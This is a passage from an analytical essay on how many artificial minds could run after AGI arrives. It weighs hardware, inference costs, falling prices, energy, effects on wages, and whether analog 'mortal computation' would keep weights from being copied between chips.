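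Byrnes didn't think competition would limit how many AGIs run, because if two companies with AGI bid for the same provider's computers, AGIs will run on them whoever wins. A pause in training or a shortage of new chips wouldn't stop anyone from running a finished model on existing chips either. Byrnes did accept that, for a time, the developer could have the only copy and not yet have signed contracts for more hardware.

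Byrnes has the stronger argument for the first few years, the period the scarcity claim covers. Frontier developers have tended to catch up with one another within months, and long contracts delay access to chips more than they prevent it. The single-cluster estimate describes the first weeks or months. Byrnes counts everyone's home computers, which is too generous for current models because few home computers could run a frontier model, but Byrnes doesn't expect AGI to be a language model. The October 2026 estimate of 33 to 171 million frontier agents is closer to the right worldwide figure, although an agent isn't always equivalent to a whole person.

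### How many would people want?

All of these figures describe what the hardware could run. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026), of the research group Rethink Priorities, also asks how many systems people would choose to use. Shiller counts an AI system as a digital mind if it shows enough of five traits: stable goals, a coherent personality, general intelligence, and the abilities to learn and to act in an environment. The definition doesn't require consciousness. It also doesn't require a broad range of human working skills, so many of Shiller's digital minds wouldn't count as artificial minds here.

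One of Shiller's forecasts rests on guesses about how quickly people will adopt digital minds for various possible uses, including virtual friends, therapists, secretaries, office workers, game characters and robots. The median is about 4.8 million digital minds in 2030 and 253 million in 2035. The uncertainty is enormous, with the upper end of the 95 percent range for 2030 at 2.3 billion. By 2050 there could be billions even without extreme assumptions. In the median case, most of the digital minds are consumer products rather than workers.

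The other forecast starts from the supply of chips. If compute grows moderately and people devote only 0.01 percent of it to digital minds, it could run 44 million of them in 2030 and 532 million in 2035. Shiller's benchmark is a small model with 7 billion weights. If each digital mind needed a model that used 50 to 300 billion weights per token, as GPT-5 may, the 44 million would fall to between 1 million and 6 million. Devoting a larger share of compute to digital minds could more than make up for that. Shiller concludes that demand will probably limit the numbers before compute does, because people may dislike humanlike machines or companies may find that plain tools do most jobs just as well.

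A shortage of that sort wouldn't support the scarcity claim, which is about cost and hardware. Shiller's totals also can't be compared directly with Davidson's or Epoch AI's, because Shiller counts each relationship with a user as a separate mind, and one loaded model might be a virtual friend to a hundred people. Shiller expects each virtual friend to be active for about six hours a week, so a hundred million of them would need only about 3.6 million running instances on average.

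Caviola and Saad used another unit, capacity for welfare, in their 2025 survey, *Futures with Digital Minds*. They asked experts how many years after the creation of the first digital mind it would take for all digital minds together to match the welfare capacity of a thousand, a million, a billion or a trillion humans. Their definition of a digital mind required conscious experience. The question suits a debate about ethics, but the total could grow quickly without much work being done, and it would leave out any system that did a lot of work without being conscious.

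### When hardware is the limit

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined the argument that cheap hardware would soon lead to human-level AI. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, summarized what their analysis implied for the number of copies. If researchers know how to write the software and are only waiting for fast enough computers, they will build the first human-level AI as soon as they can afford a machine to run it. They will then have little computing power left for a second, so the number of copies will grow only as fast as hardware improves.

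Suppose instead that the software is the hard part. Computers keep getting cheaper while researchers struggle, and by the time someone has the right idea, ordinary hardware can run many human-level AIs. The first success then leads almost at once to a large population. Writers on AI call this surplus of computing power a hardware overhang. Shulman and Sandberg concluded that human-level AI would probably arrive gradually if it came early and suddenly if it came late.

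They found evidence for both possibilities. Better hardware had clearly helped with chess, computer vision and text processing. But since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally dramatic gain in machine intelligence. Software improvements often made more difference.

Developers of language models have been short of hardware, and they have spent billions of dollars to get more of it. But they needed most of it for training and experiments, and a trained model needs only a tiny fraction of it to run. Davidson's GPT-4 cluster was about as large as OpenAI could manage at the time, and it could still run 300,000 instances. This doesn't quite fit either case, and the first argument would have predicted only a few instances. Sandberg's summary treats the hardware needed to create a mind and the hardware needed to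 run one as much the same, which is true of a program written by hand but not of a network that must first be trained on trillions of tokens.

Hardware could still limit the number of copies if the first artificial mind needs most of a large computer's capacity whenever it works. That might happen if it has to reason at great length about each task, or if thousands of instances have to work together to match one person. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that AI development is moving toward more computation at the time of use.

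## Could the cost of running them keep the first ones few?

The longer a model reasons about each task, the fewer tasks a given set of chips can handle. Ord applied this to the first artificial minds in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). OpenAI had recently shown that its o1 model did better on hard mathematics when it used more computation on each problem, and training bigger models was reportedly bringing only modest gains. Ord wrote that if developers improve their models by increasing inference a hundredfold rather than through training, their chips will serve only 1 percent as many tasks. Davidson made much the same point in a footnote to the GPT-4 estimate. A hundredfold increase in inference would reduce that estimate from 300,000 instances to 3,000, few enough to support the prediction of scarcity.

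Ord's rule of thumb is that ten times the inference compute improves a model about as much as five times (10<sup>0.7</sup>) the training compute, so a hundredfold increase in inference matches a 25-fold increase in training. On Davidson's assumptions, a developer that trained a new model on a cluster 25 times as large could run five times as many instances as before. A developer that kept the old model and cluster, but gave each instance a hundred times the compute, could run a hundredth as many as before. Part of this 500-fold difference comes from the first developer's larger cluster. If the second developer had the same cluster, it could run a quarter of the original number, and the difference would be 20-fold.

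The price of each instance would rise too. Based on earlier trends, Ord expected the first human-level systems to cost much less than human labor. But using ten times as much inference could make a system up to ten times as expensive to use. For an initial period, human-level systems might therefore cost more than people who could do the same work. Ord thought researchers could use this period to study the systems before they had much effect on society.

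Not every task needs the extra computation, though, so a mind that is expensive to run when proving theorems would still be cheap to run when answering email. Ord expects the extra computation to help most with work that takes people a long time or has answers that are easy to check, and a developer can adjust the amount to suit the task. If one task in a hundred needs a hundred times the usual computation and the rest need the usual amount, the average only about doubles.

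Developers can also shift some of the computation from running a system to training it. One way is distillation, which here means training a network to imitate the outputs of a slower system that uses more computation. DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. The program searched through thousands of moves and replies, and its network then learned to predict the results of the search without doing it. DeepMind repeated this cycle over 40 days. The final network had a rating of 3,055 without any search, roughly that of a human professional. With search it reached 5,185, so the best play still took a lot of computation.

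### What agents cost per hour

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord looked for evidence that running costs were already rising. He used a chart from METR that plots its estimates of models' time horizons against spending. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. Ord divided the cost by the time horizon to get an hourly rate. At their cheapest, the models ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer.

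Hourly costs were much higher near the limit of each model's ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 on two-hour ones, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and concluded that practical use would fall further behind METR's headline results over time.

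That conclusion seems too strong. As Ord pointed out, the chart covers few models, and METR estimated the OpenAI costs from the prices of the older o1, which may have made the estimates several times too high. Dividing spending by the horizon can also overstate the hourly rate. The chart gives the most that a model may spend on any one task, including tasks much longer than its horizon, and successes on those long tasks help to raise the horizon. Suppose a model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes two-hour tasks for $2 but needs $40 to finish an occasional eight-hour task. The division gives $20 an hour, although a typical two-hour task costs $1 an hour. The chart is better evidence that extra spending on the same model soon brings little improvement.

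A day of human-equivalent work in 2026 seems to cost between ten dollars and several hundred. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* cites reports that Apple lets some software engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day. That buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, or 25 million from Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model. These amounts assume effective prices of $60 and $12 per million output tokens, which include the cost of the much larger amount of text that a coding model has to read. Meta's employees each use about 1 million output tokens a day.

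Those engineers are still doing part of the work themselves. The best available figure for the cost of replacing a whole day of their work is still the 800,000 to 8 million tokens GPT-5 used on METR's tasks. If those are output tokens and other models need about as many, a day's work costs $48 to $480 with Opus and about $10 to $96 with Kimi. Ord's software engineer costs $960 for eight hours. The gap narrows if the model fails half the time, because two attempts cost twice as much and somebody has to notice the failure. Even so, only a large hidden cost would make the model more expensive than the engineer on tasks it can do.

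The forecast in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) implies a similar price. Li and Bye counted how many continuously running sessions of today's best models the hardware built through 2027 could support. If a fifth of that hardware did paid work at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Divided among a fifth of the 33 to 171 million agents that Epoch AI estimates, that is roughly $9 to $92 for each hour an agent runs.

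### How fast the price falls

Whatever the first artificial mind costs to run, a later one of the same ability should cost less. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, an o3 model could score 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

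In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Neil Thompson of MIT and colleagues estimated a slower fall, of fivefold to tenfold a year. They attribute it to economic forces such as competition, more efficient chips and more efficient algorithms.

Suppose the first system able to do some job costs 100 times a worker's wage. If the cost falls 13-fold a year and the wage stays the same, the two become equal after

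ln 100 ÷ ln 13 = 1.8 years.

The wait depends on the starting cost and how fast that cost falls. The last column of the table below assumes that only the chips improve. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys has risen about 49 percent a year.

| First system's cost | Falling 13-fold a year | Falling 5-fold a year | Better chips alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the wage | 11 months | 17 months | 5.8 years |
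| 100 times the wage | 1.8 years | 2.9 years | 11.5 years |
| 1,000 times the wage | 2.7 years | 4.3 years | 17.3 years |

Most of the decline therefore has to come from better software, smaller models and competition. Roodman and Bye also found that prices fall fastest just after a level of ability first appears, by 75-fold a year, and that the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. If the rate slowed evenly over those two years, the cost of running the system in the example would fall to the worker's wage after about 16 months.

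Costs may fall more slowly for the hardest work. Test questions are short and have known answers, while a company that hands over a month-long project also pays for failed attempts and for people to check the result. A reader named Mira made this point in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, and expected the full cost of open-ended work to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. Even among the tests, prices fell only 7- to 10-fold a year for games, compared with 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. Thompson and colleagues add that much of the recent progress on advanced tests required more expensive models, so the newest abilities can stay expensive while older ones get cheaper.

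Some of the early fall in price may also come from shrinking profit margins. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge extra for a new ability, until competitors catch up. A company without enough chips to serve all its customers would have less reason to cut its price.

Subsidies also complicate the comparison. In *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall*, Morales (2026) reported that the usage in a $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost as much as $14,000 at the per-token prices OpenAI charges software developers. A subscription price is therefore a poor guide to what heavy use costs the company. The per-token prices probably aren't subsidized in the same way. Epoch AI guesses that about half of what OpenAI charges for its GPT models is gross profit.

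High running costs could keep artificial minds few for the first two or three years, but only if the first ones cost about 100 times a worker's wage to run. Present models cost less than people for the work they can do, so such a high starting cost would depart from the pattern so far. It could happen if the last few human abilities for AI to match need far more reasoning than the rest.

### Twenty watts and two hundred kilowatts

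A human brain runs on about 20 watts. A machine that needed 10,000 times as much would draw 200 kilowatts. At 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, a low American price, its electricity would cost $18 an hour, which is more than the federal minimum wage of $7.25 but much less than a software engineer's pay. At 1,000 times the brain's power, the electricity would cost $1.80 an hour, less than almost any American worker earns.

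The small number of such machines that could run would be a bigger problem than the bill. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, enough to supply about 1.5 million American homes. That could have run only about 9,500 machines at 200 kilowatts each, even if OpenAI had stopped all other work. Minds that needed this much power would be scarce, as the skeptics predict.

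Today's models are far more efficient than that. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts ran the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips, so each used about 1.1 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. Epoch AI estimated 7 million human-equivalents by assuming that about 480,000 of these chips were running models. That comes to about 75 watts for each human-equivalent, less than four times what a brain uses and a little less than Neyer's 90 watts for a whole person. At the bottom of Epoch AI's range, 400,000 human-equivalents, each would use 1.3 kilowatts, as much as 65 brains. Even then, the electricity for each would cost about 12 cents an hour.

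These figures apply only to tasks that GPT-5 could do, and a full artificial mind may need more power. Even if it needed 130 kilowatts, a hundred times the pessimistic figure, its electricity would cost less than an engineer earns. But there wouldn't be enough power stations or chips to run many such minds.

### The supply of chips

OpenAI used the equivalent of about 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, roughly a 17-fold increase in two years. In 2025 it split its compute about evenly between serving customers and research, which includes training. At the end of that year, Google DeepMind had an estimated 1.6 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic had 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab had 1 million and SpaceX's had 600,000. Together, the five had about 6 million.

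The top companies can't keep growing that fast just by taking a larger share of the world's chips. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 percent of global AI compute, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Once they use most of it, their growth will depend on how many chips the world produces. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Spending on the buildout is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so Epoch AI thinks speeding up the buildout further would take dramatic economic changes.

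The number of agents the hardware can run has grown faster than its raw computing power. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold over the year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips have improved more at moving data in and out of memory, which often limits how fast a model runs, than at arithmetic.

Demand seems to be growing faster still. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them from a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold. If that continues, the largest models will get more expensive to use and ordinary users will switch to smaller ones. Epoch AI doesn't expect those users to lose much, because small models soon match earlier large ones.

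There were signs of a shortage of computing power in 2026. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes Claude users who reached their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes, after Anthropic tightened the limits at busy times of day. OpenAI began shutting down Sora, its video generator, while its coding assistant grew to 4 million developers a week. In the same article, the policy researcher Lennart Heim says the companies couldn't just buy more hardware because chipmakers won't build factories without firm orders, memory makers have run out of factory space, and makers of gas turbines for power plants can't suddenly multiply their output after a decade of flat sales.

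Agents make the shortage worse because they process so much text. A model stores intermediate results for all the text in use, and these fill the chips' memory. Epoch AI calculated that a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips reaches its maximum output with about 870 simultaneous users if each request contains 8,000 tokens. At 25,000 tokens per request, that number falls to 130 users, fewer than two per chip.

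*How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026), by the Belgian research institute imec, reports that eight Nvidia B300 chips could serve 16 coding sessions at once with Kimi K3, a large open-weight model whose weights alone took up 1.4 terabytes. The sessions were about eight times slower than Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in imec's comparison, but Kimi K3 solved 86 percent of the tasks, against 62.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. imec warns that some of the tasks may have been in Kimi K3's training data.

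At two sessions per chip, the roughly 1.5 million chips of this type that Epoch AI counted at the end of 2025 could run 3 million sessions. These chips were a minority of the world's AI hardware, and a large company would probably use them more efficiently than imec did. The limits that annoyed Claude users therefore suggest that a great many people wanted to run models, since there was enough hardware for millions of sessions.

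Compute can also be scarcer in one country than in another. Epoch AI estimates in *Our latest work* that Huawei's AI data center in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

A Chinese company can copy a file of weights as easily as an American company can, but a shortage of chips would limit how many instances it could run. Ord similarly argues that if most of the cost of a powerful system comes from running it, a thief who steals the weights still has to get the chips to run them.

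### Agents already at work

At current prices, a large company can afford a very large team of agents. Running 10,000 of them on one problem for 100 hours would take a million agent-hours, as many hours as 500 people work in a year. At the $9 to $92 an hour implied by Li and Bye's forecast, the project would cost $9 million to $92 million.

That is far less than the $5 billion or so OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. But if the first artificial mind cost a hundred times as much to run, as in Ord's argument, the same project would cost between $900 million and $9.2 billion, and hardly anyone would attempt it.

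Actual use is much larger than that, despite the shortage. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, counting both input and output. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that the whole world uses 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. If one token in nine was output, the models produced about 48 trillion output tokens a day. At GPT-5's rate on METR's tasks, that would be enough for 6 million to 60 million days of human work each day. The real amount of work is surely lower, because many of those tokens go into search summaries and casual chat, often from small models. Still, the computing power to produce them already exists, and its owners could use it for something else.

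### What scarce compute does to wages

Compute can stay scarce even when there are a great many artificial minds, because people keep finding more work for them. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo models the long-run effect on human workers. Restrepo assumes that compute can eventually do all economically valuable work and that its supply keeps growing. As the supply grows, the economy automates everything that would otherwise hold back growth. People may still do some of the less essential work, and their wages settle at the value of the compute needed to replace them.

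The cost of running an artificial mind depends on what else the compute could be used for. Suppose a server can do either an hour of an accountant's work or an hour of drug research worth $50. Using it for accounting costs $50 in lost research, even if the electricity and wear cost only $2. An employer would rather pay a human accountant $40 and use the server for research. If servers became so plentiful that the best other use of an extra one was worth only $5 an hour, the accountant couldn't earn more than $5 for the same hour.

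Scarce compute therefore keeps human work valuable, although artificial minds don't have to be few in the model. Owners still follow Hanson's rule and add copies until a copy earns only its running cost, but that cost now includes whatever the hardware could have earned elsewhere. In the long run, compute grows while the number of human brains barely does, so in Restrepo's model workers' share of income falls toward zero. People with jobs could still be paid well if the compute needed to replace them were more valuable in other uses.

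## Can an artificial mind be separated from its hardware?

Every estimate so far assumes that an owner can load the same weights onto any suitable chip and get the same mind. This is true of today's models only because engineers have worked hard to make it true.

Digital chips represent zeros and ones with ranges of voltage. Suppose a circuit treats anything below 0.3 volts as a zero and anything above 0.7 volts as a one. If one transistor puts out 0.92 volts and its neighbor 0.97, both signals count as ones, and the next circuit restores them to full strength. Small differences between chips therefore disappear at every step instead of adding up. But the switches have to work almost perfectly, because a single flipped bit can cause a catastrophic failure, as Abreu notes in *Concepts and Paradigms for Neuromorphic Programming* (2023).

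Chips also need a common list of operations, called an instruction set. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) compares it to a contract between hardware and software. Intel and AMD design their processors differently, but both follow the x86 instruction set, so they can run the same programs, including code from forty years ago. Before instruction sets, every new processor required a complete rewrite of its software.

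AI chips from different makers often have different instruction sets, so moving a model between them means translating the program that does the arithmetic. The weights can stay the same. The results may differ slightly, because computers round numbers and the order of the additions affects the rounding. If each result is rounded to three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, but adding the two 0.4s first gives 101. A model may therefore occasionally produce a different word on a different chip, but it doesn't need to be retrained.

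### Mortal computation

Analog chips do similar arithmetic with continuous quantities, such as electric currents, and can use much less energy. A common design stores each weight as the conductance of a tiny component, meaning how easily current flows through it. A voltage across the component produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and currents that meet on a shared wire add up:

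*I* = *G*<sub>1</sub>*V*<sub>1</sub> + *G*<sub>2</sub>*V*<sub>2</sub> + … + *G*<sub>n</sub>*V*<sub>n</sub>.

Most of the computation in a neural network consists of such sums. The chip computes each sum in one step, and it doesn't have to fetch weights from a separate memory, because the components that store them also do the multiplying.

No two components are quite alike. Suppose a network needs a weight of 0.50, and the component on chip A delivers only 94 percent of the value it is set to. A network that learns on chip A will end up with a setting of 0.532, because 0.94 × 0.532 = 0.50. If somebody copies that setting to chip B, where the matching component delivers 106 percent, the weight will be 0.564, about 13 percent too high. A large network has billions of weights, and each would be wrong by a different amount.

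Engineers usually try to suppress these differences. In a 2022 paper on a new learning algorithm, Hinton proposed letting each device exploit them instead. The weights a device learned would then be "only useful for that specific hardware instance" (quoted in Kleiner 2024, *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*). Hinton called this kind of computation mortal because the knowledge dies with the device. Ordinary software is immortal in this sense because its owner can run it on another machine.

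Giving up the ability to run the same network on different hardware would save energy, and manufacturers would no longer have to make every chip so precisely. *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hinton thought this might be the only way to run a network with a trillion weights on a few watts. But he added that somebody would have to find a way to train hardware whose exact properties nobody knows.

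### Learning on unknown hardware

The usual training method, backpropagation, doesn't meet that condition. It runs an example through the network, measures the error at the end, and works backward through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed. That calculation requires an exact description of what each layer did to its input. For an analog chip, only an approximate description is available, and its inaccuracies lead to wrong corrections.

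Hinton's alternative, the forward-forward algorithm, replaces the backward calculation with another forward one. The network sees real examples and fake ones, such as a picture of a seven with the correct label and the same picture with the label "three." Each layer adjusts its own weights to respond strongly to real examples and weakly to fakes. In the simplest version, the strength of the response, or "goodness," is the sum of the squares of the layer's activities:

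*g* = *y*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + *y*<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup> + … + *y*<sub>n</sub><sup>2</sup>.

The layer assigns a probability of 1/(1 + e<sup>θ − *g*</sup>) to an example being real, where θ is a threshold. It can learn from its own activity alone, so training it doesn't require a model of unknown quirks elsewhere in the chip.

*A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (Ororbia, Mali and colleagues, 2024) lists four features of backpropagation that make it hard to use on brain-like hardware. Errors travel back through the same weights that carried the signal forward, each layer must wait for the layers before it to compute their outputs, its weights can't be corrected until the layers after it have finished, and the backward pass is a different calculation from the forward pass. Of the six families of alternatives the review compares, it credits just one with removing all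 four features: forward-only learning, which includes Hinton's method.

Other training methods rely more on the circuit's own physics. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) describes equilibrium propagation, in which a circuit settles into a stable state twice, once freely and once while a weak force nudges its outputs toward the right answer. Each weight then changes according to the difference between the squared voltages across its component in the two states. The voltages are measured on the real circuit, so they already include the effects of its flaws.

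None of these methods has trained anything close to a frontier model. Hinton himself wrote in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that backpropagation scales much better than any procedure found so far for analog hardware.

### Imitation and shared weights

If its weights can't be transferred to other hardware, a mortal device can pass on its knowledge only by teaching. A younger device has to learn to produce the same outputs as the older one. Hinton calls this "a slow and painful process" and compares it with human education.

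Copies of a digital network can share what they learn directly. Suppose two copies start with a certain weight at 0.50 and train on different texts. Training would raise the weight by 0.04 in one copy and lower it by 0.02 in the other. The training program averages these changes and sets the weight to 0.51 in both, so each copy learns something from a text it never read. This works only because the weight has the same function in both copies. An averaged weight might be useless to two analog devices that had each learned to compensate for their own flaws.

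In CEOInterviews' interview transcript *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton estimates that copies with a trillion connections share on the order of a trillion bits per exchange. A spoken sentence carries about 100 bits, according to *Hinton*, one listener's notes on a Hinton lecture. A trillion bits would then be 10 billion sentences, which would take nearly 1,600 years to say at one every five seconds.

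That comparison probably exaggerates the gap in useful knowledge, since many of the trillion bits may repeat what the other copies already have. Machines can also learn by imitating each other much faster than people learn through conversation. A student network can learn at electronic speed from the probabilities its teacher assigns to every possible next word, which contain more information than the chosen word alone. Training a mortal machine therefore wouldn't necessarily take the twenty years that educating a person does.

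Averaging also has limits. It works well during training because the copies start from identical weights and combine their changes often, but lukeprog's scattered sub-agents might not.

### A formal definition

Kleiner tries to make the distinction precise. A computation is immortal if one can build it from a class of reference computations, by performing them in some order and feeding the results of some into others. Otherwise it is mortal. For a program on an ordinary chip, the reference computations are the instructions in the chip's instruction set. So any system that can perform an immortal computation must also be able to perform its reference computations.

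Taken literally, the definition is too easy to satisfy. If we choose *c* itself as the only reference computation, every computation is immortal. Kleiner's explanation rules this out by treating the reference as a standard that a whole class of hardware implements. But that seems to make mortality depend partly on manufacturing, because a computation that only one device can perform would be mortal until a factory built a second such device.

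Kleiner also points out that Hinton's idea has two readings. A mortal computation might be an ordinary one whose details no outside programmer knows, or it might depend on properties of the hardware that go beyond what any ordinary program can do. Only the second would make copying impossible in principle, because better instruments could reveal details that are merely unknown.

The mathematics of analog computers supports the more modest reading. Olivier Bournez, who wrote the theoretical part of the review by Ulmann and colleagues, explains that an idealized analog computer and a digital one can compute the same functions. Some theoretical analog machines can compute more, but only with infinitely precise numbers and no noise, and they lose this advantage once they have to tolerate small disturbances. A digital machine could therefore compute whatever a real analog mind computes, though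 it might need far more resources to do so.

### Does general intelligence require it?

Ororbia and Friston (2023) go further than Hinton in *Mortal Computation*, arguing that mortal computing is the way to reach AGI and that researchers may have to abandon immortal computing. If they are right, early artificial minds could be as hard to copy as brains.

Part of their case is about energy. Physics sets a minimum for erasing one bit of information,

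*E* ≥ *k*<sub>B</sub>*T* ln 2,

where *T* is the temperature and *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. Conventional computers use far more, partly because moving data between memory and processor takes nearly 100 times as much energy as the arithmetic. Brains avoid this by computing in the same place that they store what they have learned.

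That is a good argument for computing inside memory, but it doesn't show that every device needs its own weights. In *Hinton*, a 2023 LessWrong discussion, the pseudonymous writer "the gears to ascension" made the same point and thought computing in memory was enough to get the benefits Hinton had in mind. Energy use also affects a mind's running cost more than its abilities, and current models already seem to use less power than a few brains for much of their work.

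Ororbia and Friston also argue that human thought depends on the human body, because people recalling an experience reuse the brain systems that handled the original perception and action. But even if an artificial mind needs a body, the body needn't be unique, since a factory could build a thousand nearly identical robots and load the same weights into each.

Ororbia and Friston's most distinctive argument is that intelligence grows out of an organism's struggle to stay alive in surroundings that could kill it. The success of digital models is hard to reconcile with a strong version of this claim. These models have no metabolism or body, and if one copy is deleted, the others preserve everything it contained. Yet they complete software tasks that take skilled people hours, and developers keep extending what they can do. Ororbia and Friston could reply that animals still adapt to new surroundings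 more efficiently, but the artificial minds that matter here need to do intellectual work rather than survive in the wild.

Nothing comparable has been done on analog machines. The language system that Ulmann and colleagues single out is a design that moves one resource-intensive step of a language model into analog memory, and it handles text about as well as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The brain is still the best evidence for mortal computation, but it shows only that a general intelligence can run on such hardware, not that it has to. Hinton himself concluded that large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge.

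### Moving weights between analog chips

Even if intelligence doesn't require analog hardware, companies might choose it to save power, so it matters how hard analog networks are to copy in practice. Ulmann and colleagues say that engineers can't simply train an analog network once and copy its weights to other devices, but have to train it, or at least fine-tune it, on each device that will run it. The weights may also drift during use, so the owner may have to repeat the process.

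How much accuracy a copied network loses depends on how much the chips differ. *The Reciprocal tau-Cell* (2026) describes a small classifier that was trained in software and then copied into circuits whose transistors switch on at randomly different voltages. With a mismatch of 1.3 millivolts, the network classified 93.3 percent of the test examples correctly. At 3 millivolts, which represents smaller transistors, the median of ten circuits was 86.7 percent. At 5 millivolts, the median was 76.7 percent, and the worst circuit got 53 percent right.

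The developers then continued training each of the four worst circuits, starting from the copied weights. Accuracy rose from between 53 and 63 percent to between 88 and 96 percent, recovering most of what had been lost in copying.

Retraining every device separately would be a lot of work in a large fleet. Gao and Zheng (2026), in *LCAP*, looked for a way that takes less work, using simulated photonic chips, which compute with light. They first trained a network to recognize handwritten digits on a perfect chip and loaded the same weights onto 30 imperfect ones. Next they used weights adjusted to work well across 80 other imperfect chips. Finally, they sent 32 fixed test signals through each new chip and used its responses to predict a small individual correction, with no further training on that chip.

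| | Weights for a perfect chip | Shared correction | Shared and individual correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 80.4% | 92.7% | 93.4% |
| Worst chip | 60.2% | 89.2% | 90.5% |

The shared correction, which the developer has to work out only once, accounts for about 95 percent of the average gain. That share may partly reflect how Gao and Zheng built the simulation. A quarter of the variation in one important kind of error followed a fixed pattern on every chip, and much of the rest came from a few common types of flaw. They based this structure on research into real photonic chips but chose the proportions themselves.

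Measurements on manufactured chips are rarer. Raghav, Maheshwari and colleagues (2025), in *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip*, built a tiny analog network of 16 neurons that tells whether an arrow in an 8-by-8-pixel image points up, down, left or right. They fixed the weights in the sizes of the chip's capacitors, so they couldn't retrain individual chips. They had ten chips made, chose five at random and ran 4,078 images through each ten times. The software version was right 98.65 percent of the time, and each chip's average accuracy was between 0.84 and 2.18 percentage points lower.

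About 90 percent of the images got the same answer as in software on every chip in every run. For the rest, the two voltages that a neuron compares tended to be almost equal. This is encouraging for mass-producing analog networks, but sorting four kinds of arrow is very easy, and small errors can build up over many more layers in a deep network.

A developer can often fix errors by including the physical chip in the training process. *OpenMENA* (2025) describes an open-source board for experiments with memristors, components that keep the resistance they are set to. After writing the weights, its software measures what the chip does and adjusts later parts of the network to correct for the errors. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) proposes training the weights on the chip itself, so that they compensate for its fixed flaws.

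Both methods improve performance on a particular chip, but they also tie the network more closely to it, because weights that compensate for one chip's flaws are wrong for another. The practical solution is to keep a digital master copy and calibrate every chip from that rather than from another chip.

### What calibration would cost

The cost of calibration determines whether analog minds would be scarce. Call it *c* per device. If training the first model costs *F* and a developer equips *n* devices, the average cost of a device's knowledge is

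*F*/*n* + *c*.

In the earlier example, *F* was $100 million. If each new device needed full training, as a brain does, *c* would also be about $100 million, and a thousand devices would cost about $100 billion. If calibration cost 1 percent as much as training, a thousand devices would cost $1.1 billion. If calibration took a few dozen measurements, as in Gao and Zheng's simulation, the total would barely exceed $100 million.

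The experiments so far point toward the lower end of the cost range, but they used very small networks. According to Wright and colleagues, programmable chips that store weights as conductances have held fewer than 100 million weights each. A model with a trillion weights would need more than 10,000 of these chips, all calibrated to work together, and nobody has shown that this is possible or that it would be cheap.

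Living neurons would make copying harder still. Ulmann and colleagues include neural cultures and organoids (small clumps of tissue grown from cells) among the systems used for computing. A memory in living tissue can depend on the position and history of each cell. In one experiment with a bacterial film, a brief light signal changed the electrical state of the cells it fell on, and the change lasted more than three hours. Copying such a memory would require reading the state of the cells and recreating it in others.

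Copying the wiring of a neural culture can produce similar general behavior, but it isn't enough to transfer what that culture has learned. The same review describes an electronic network of 59 oscillators that reproduces the connections in a culture of living neurons. Some parts of the network became sources of information and others receivers, much as in brain recordings. But the electronics don't imitate individual neurons, and the review warns against treating such networks as replicas of neural tissue.

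### Reading the weights back out

A device that did all its learning in place, with no file ever saved, has no master copy. Hinton had this case in mind. One reply is that extracting the weights would be a fairly modest engineering problem, perhaps a few years' work for a small research field, and much easier than building the artificial mind.

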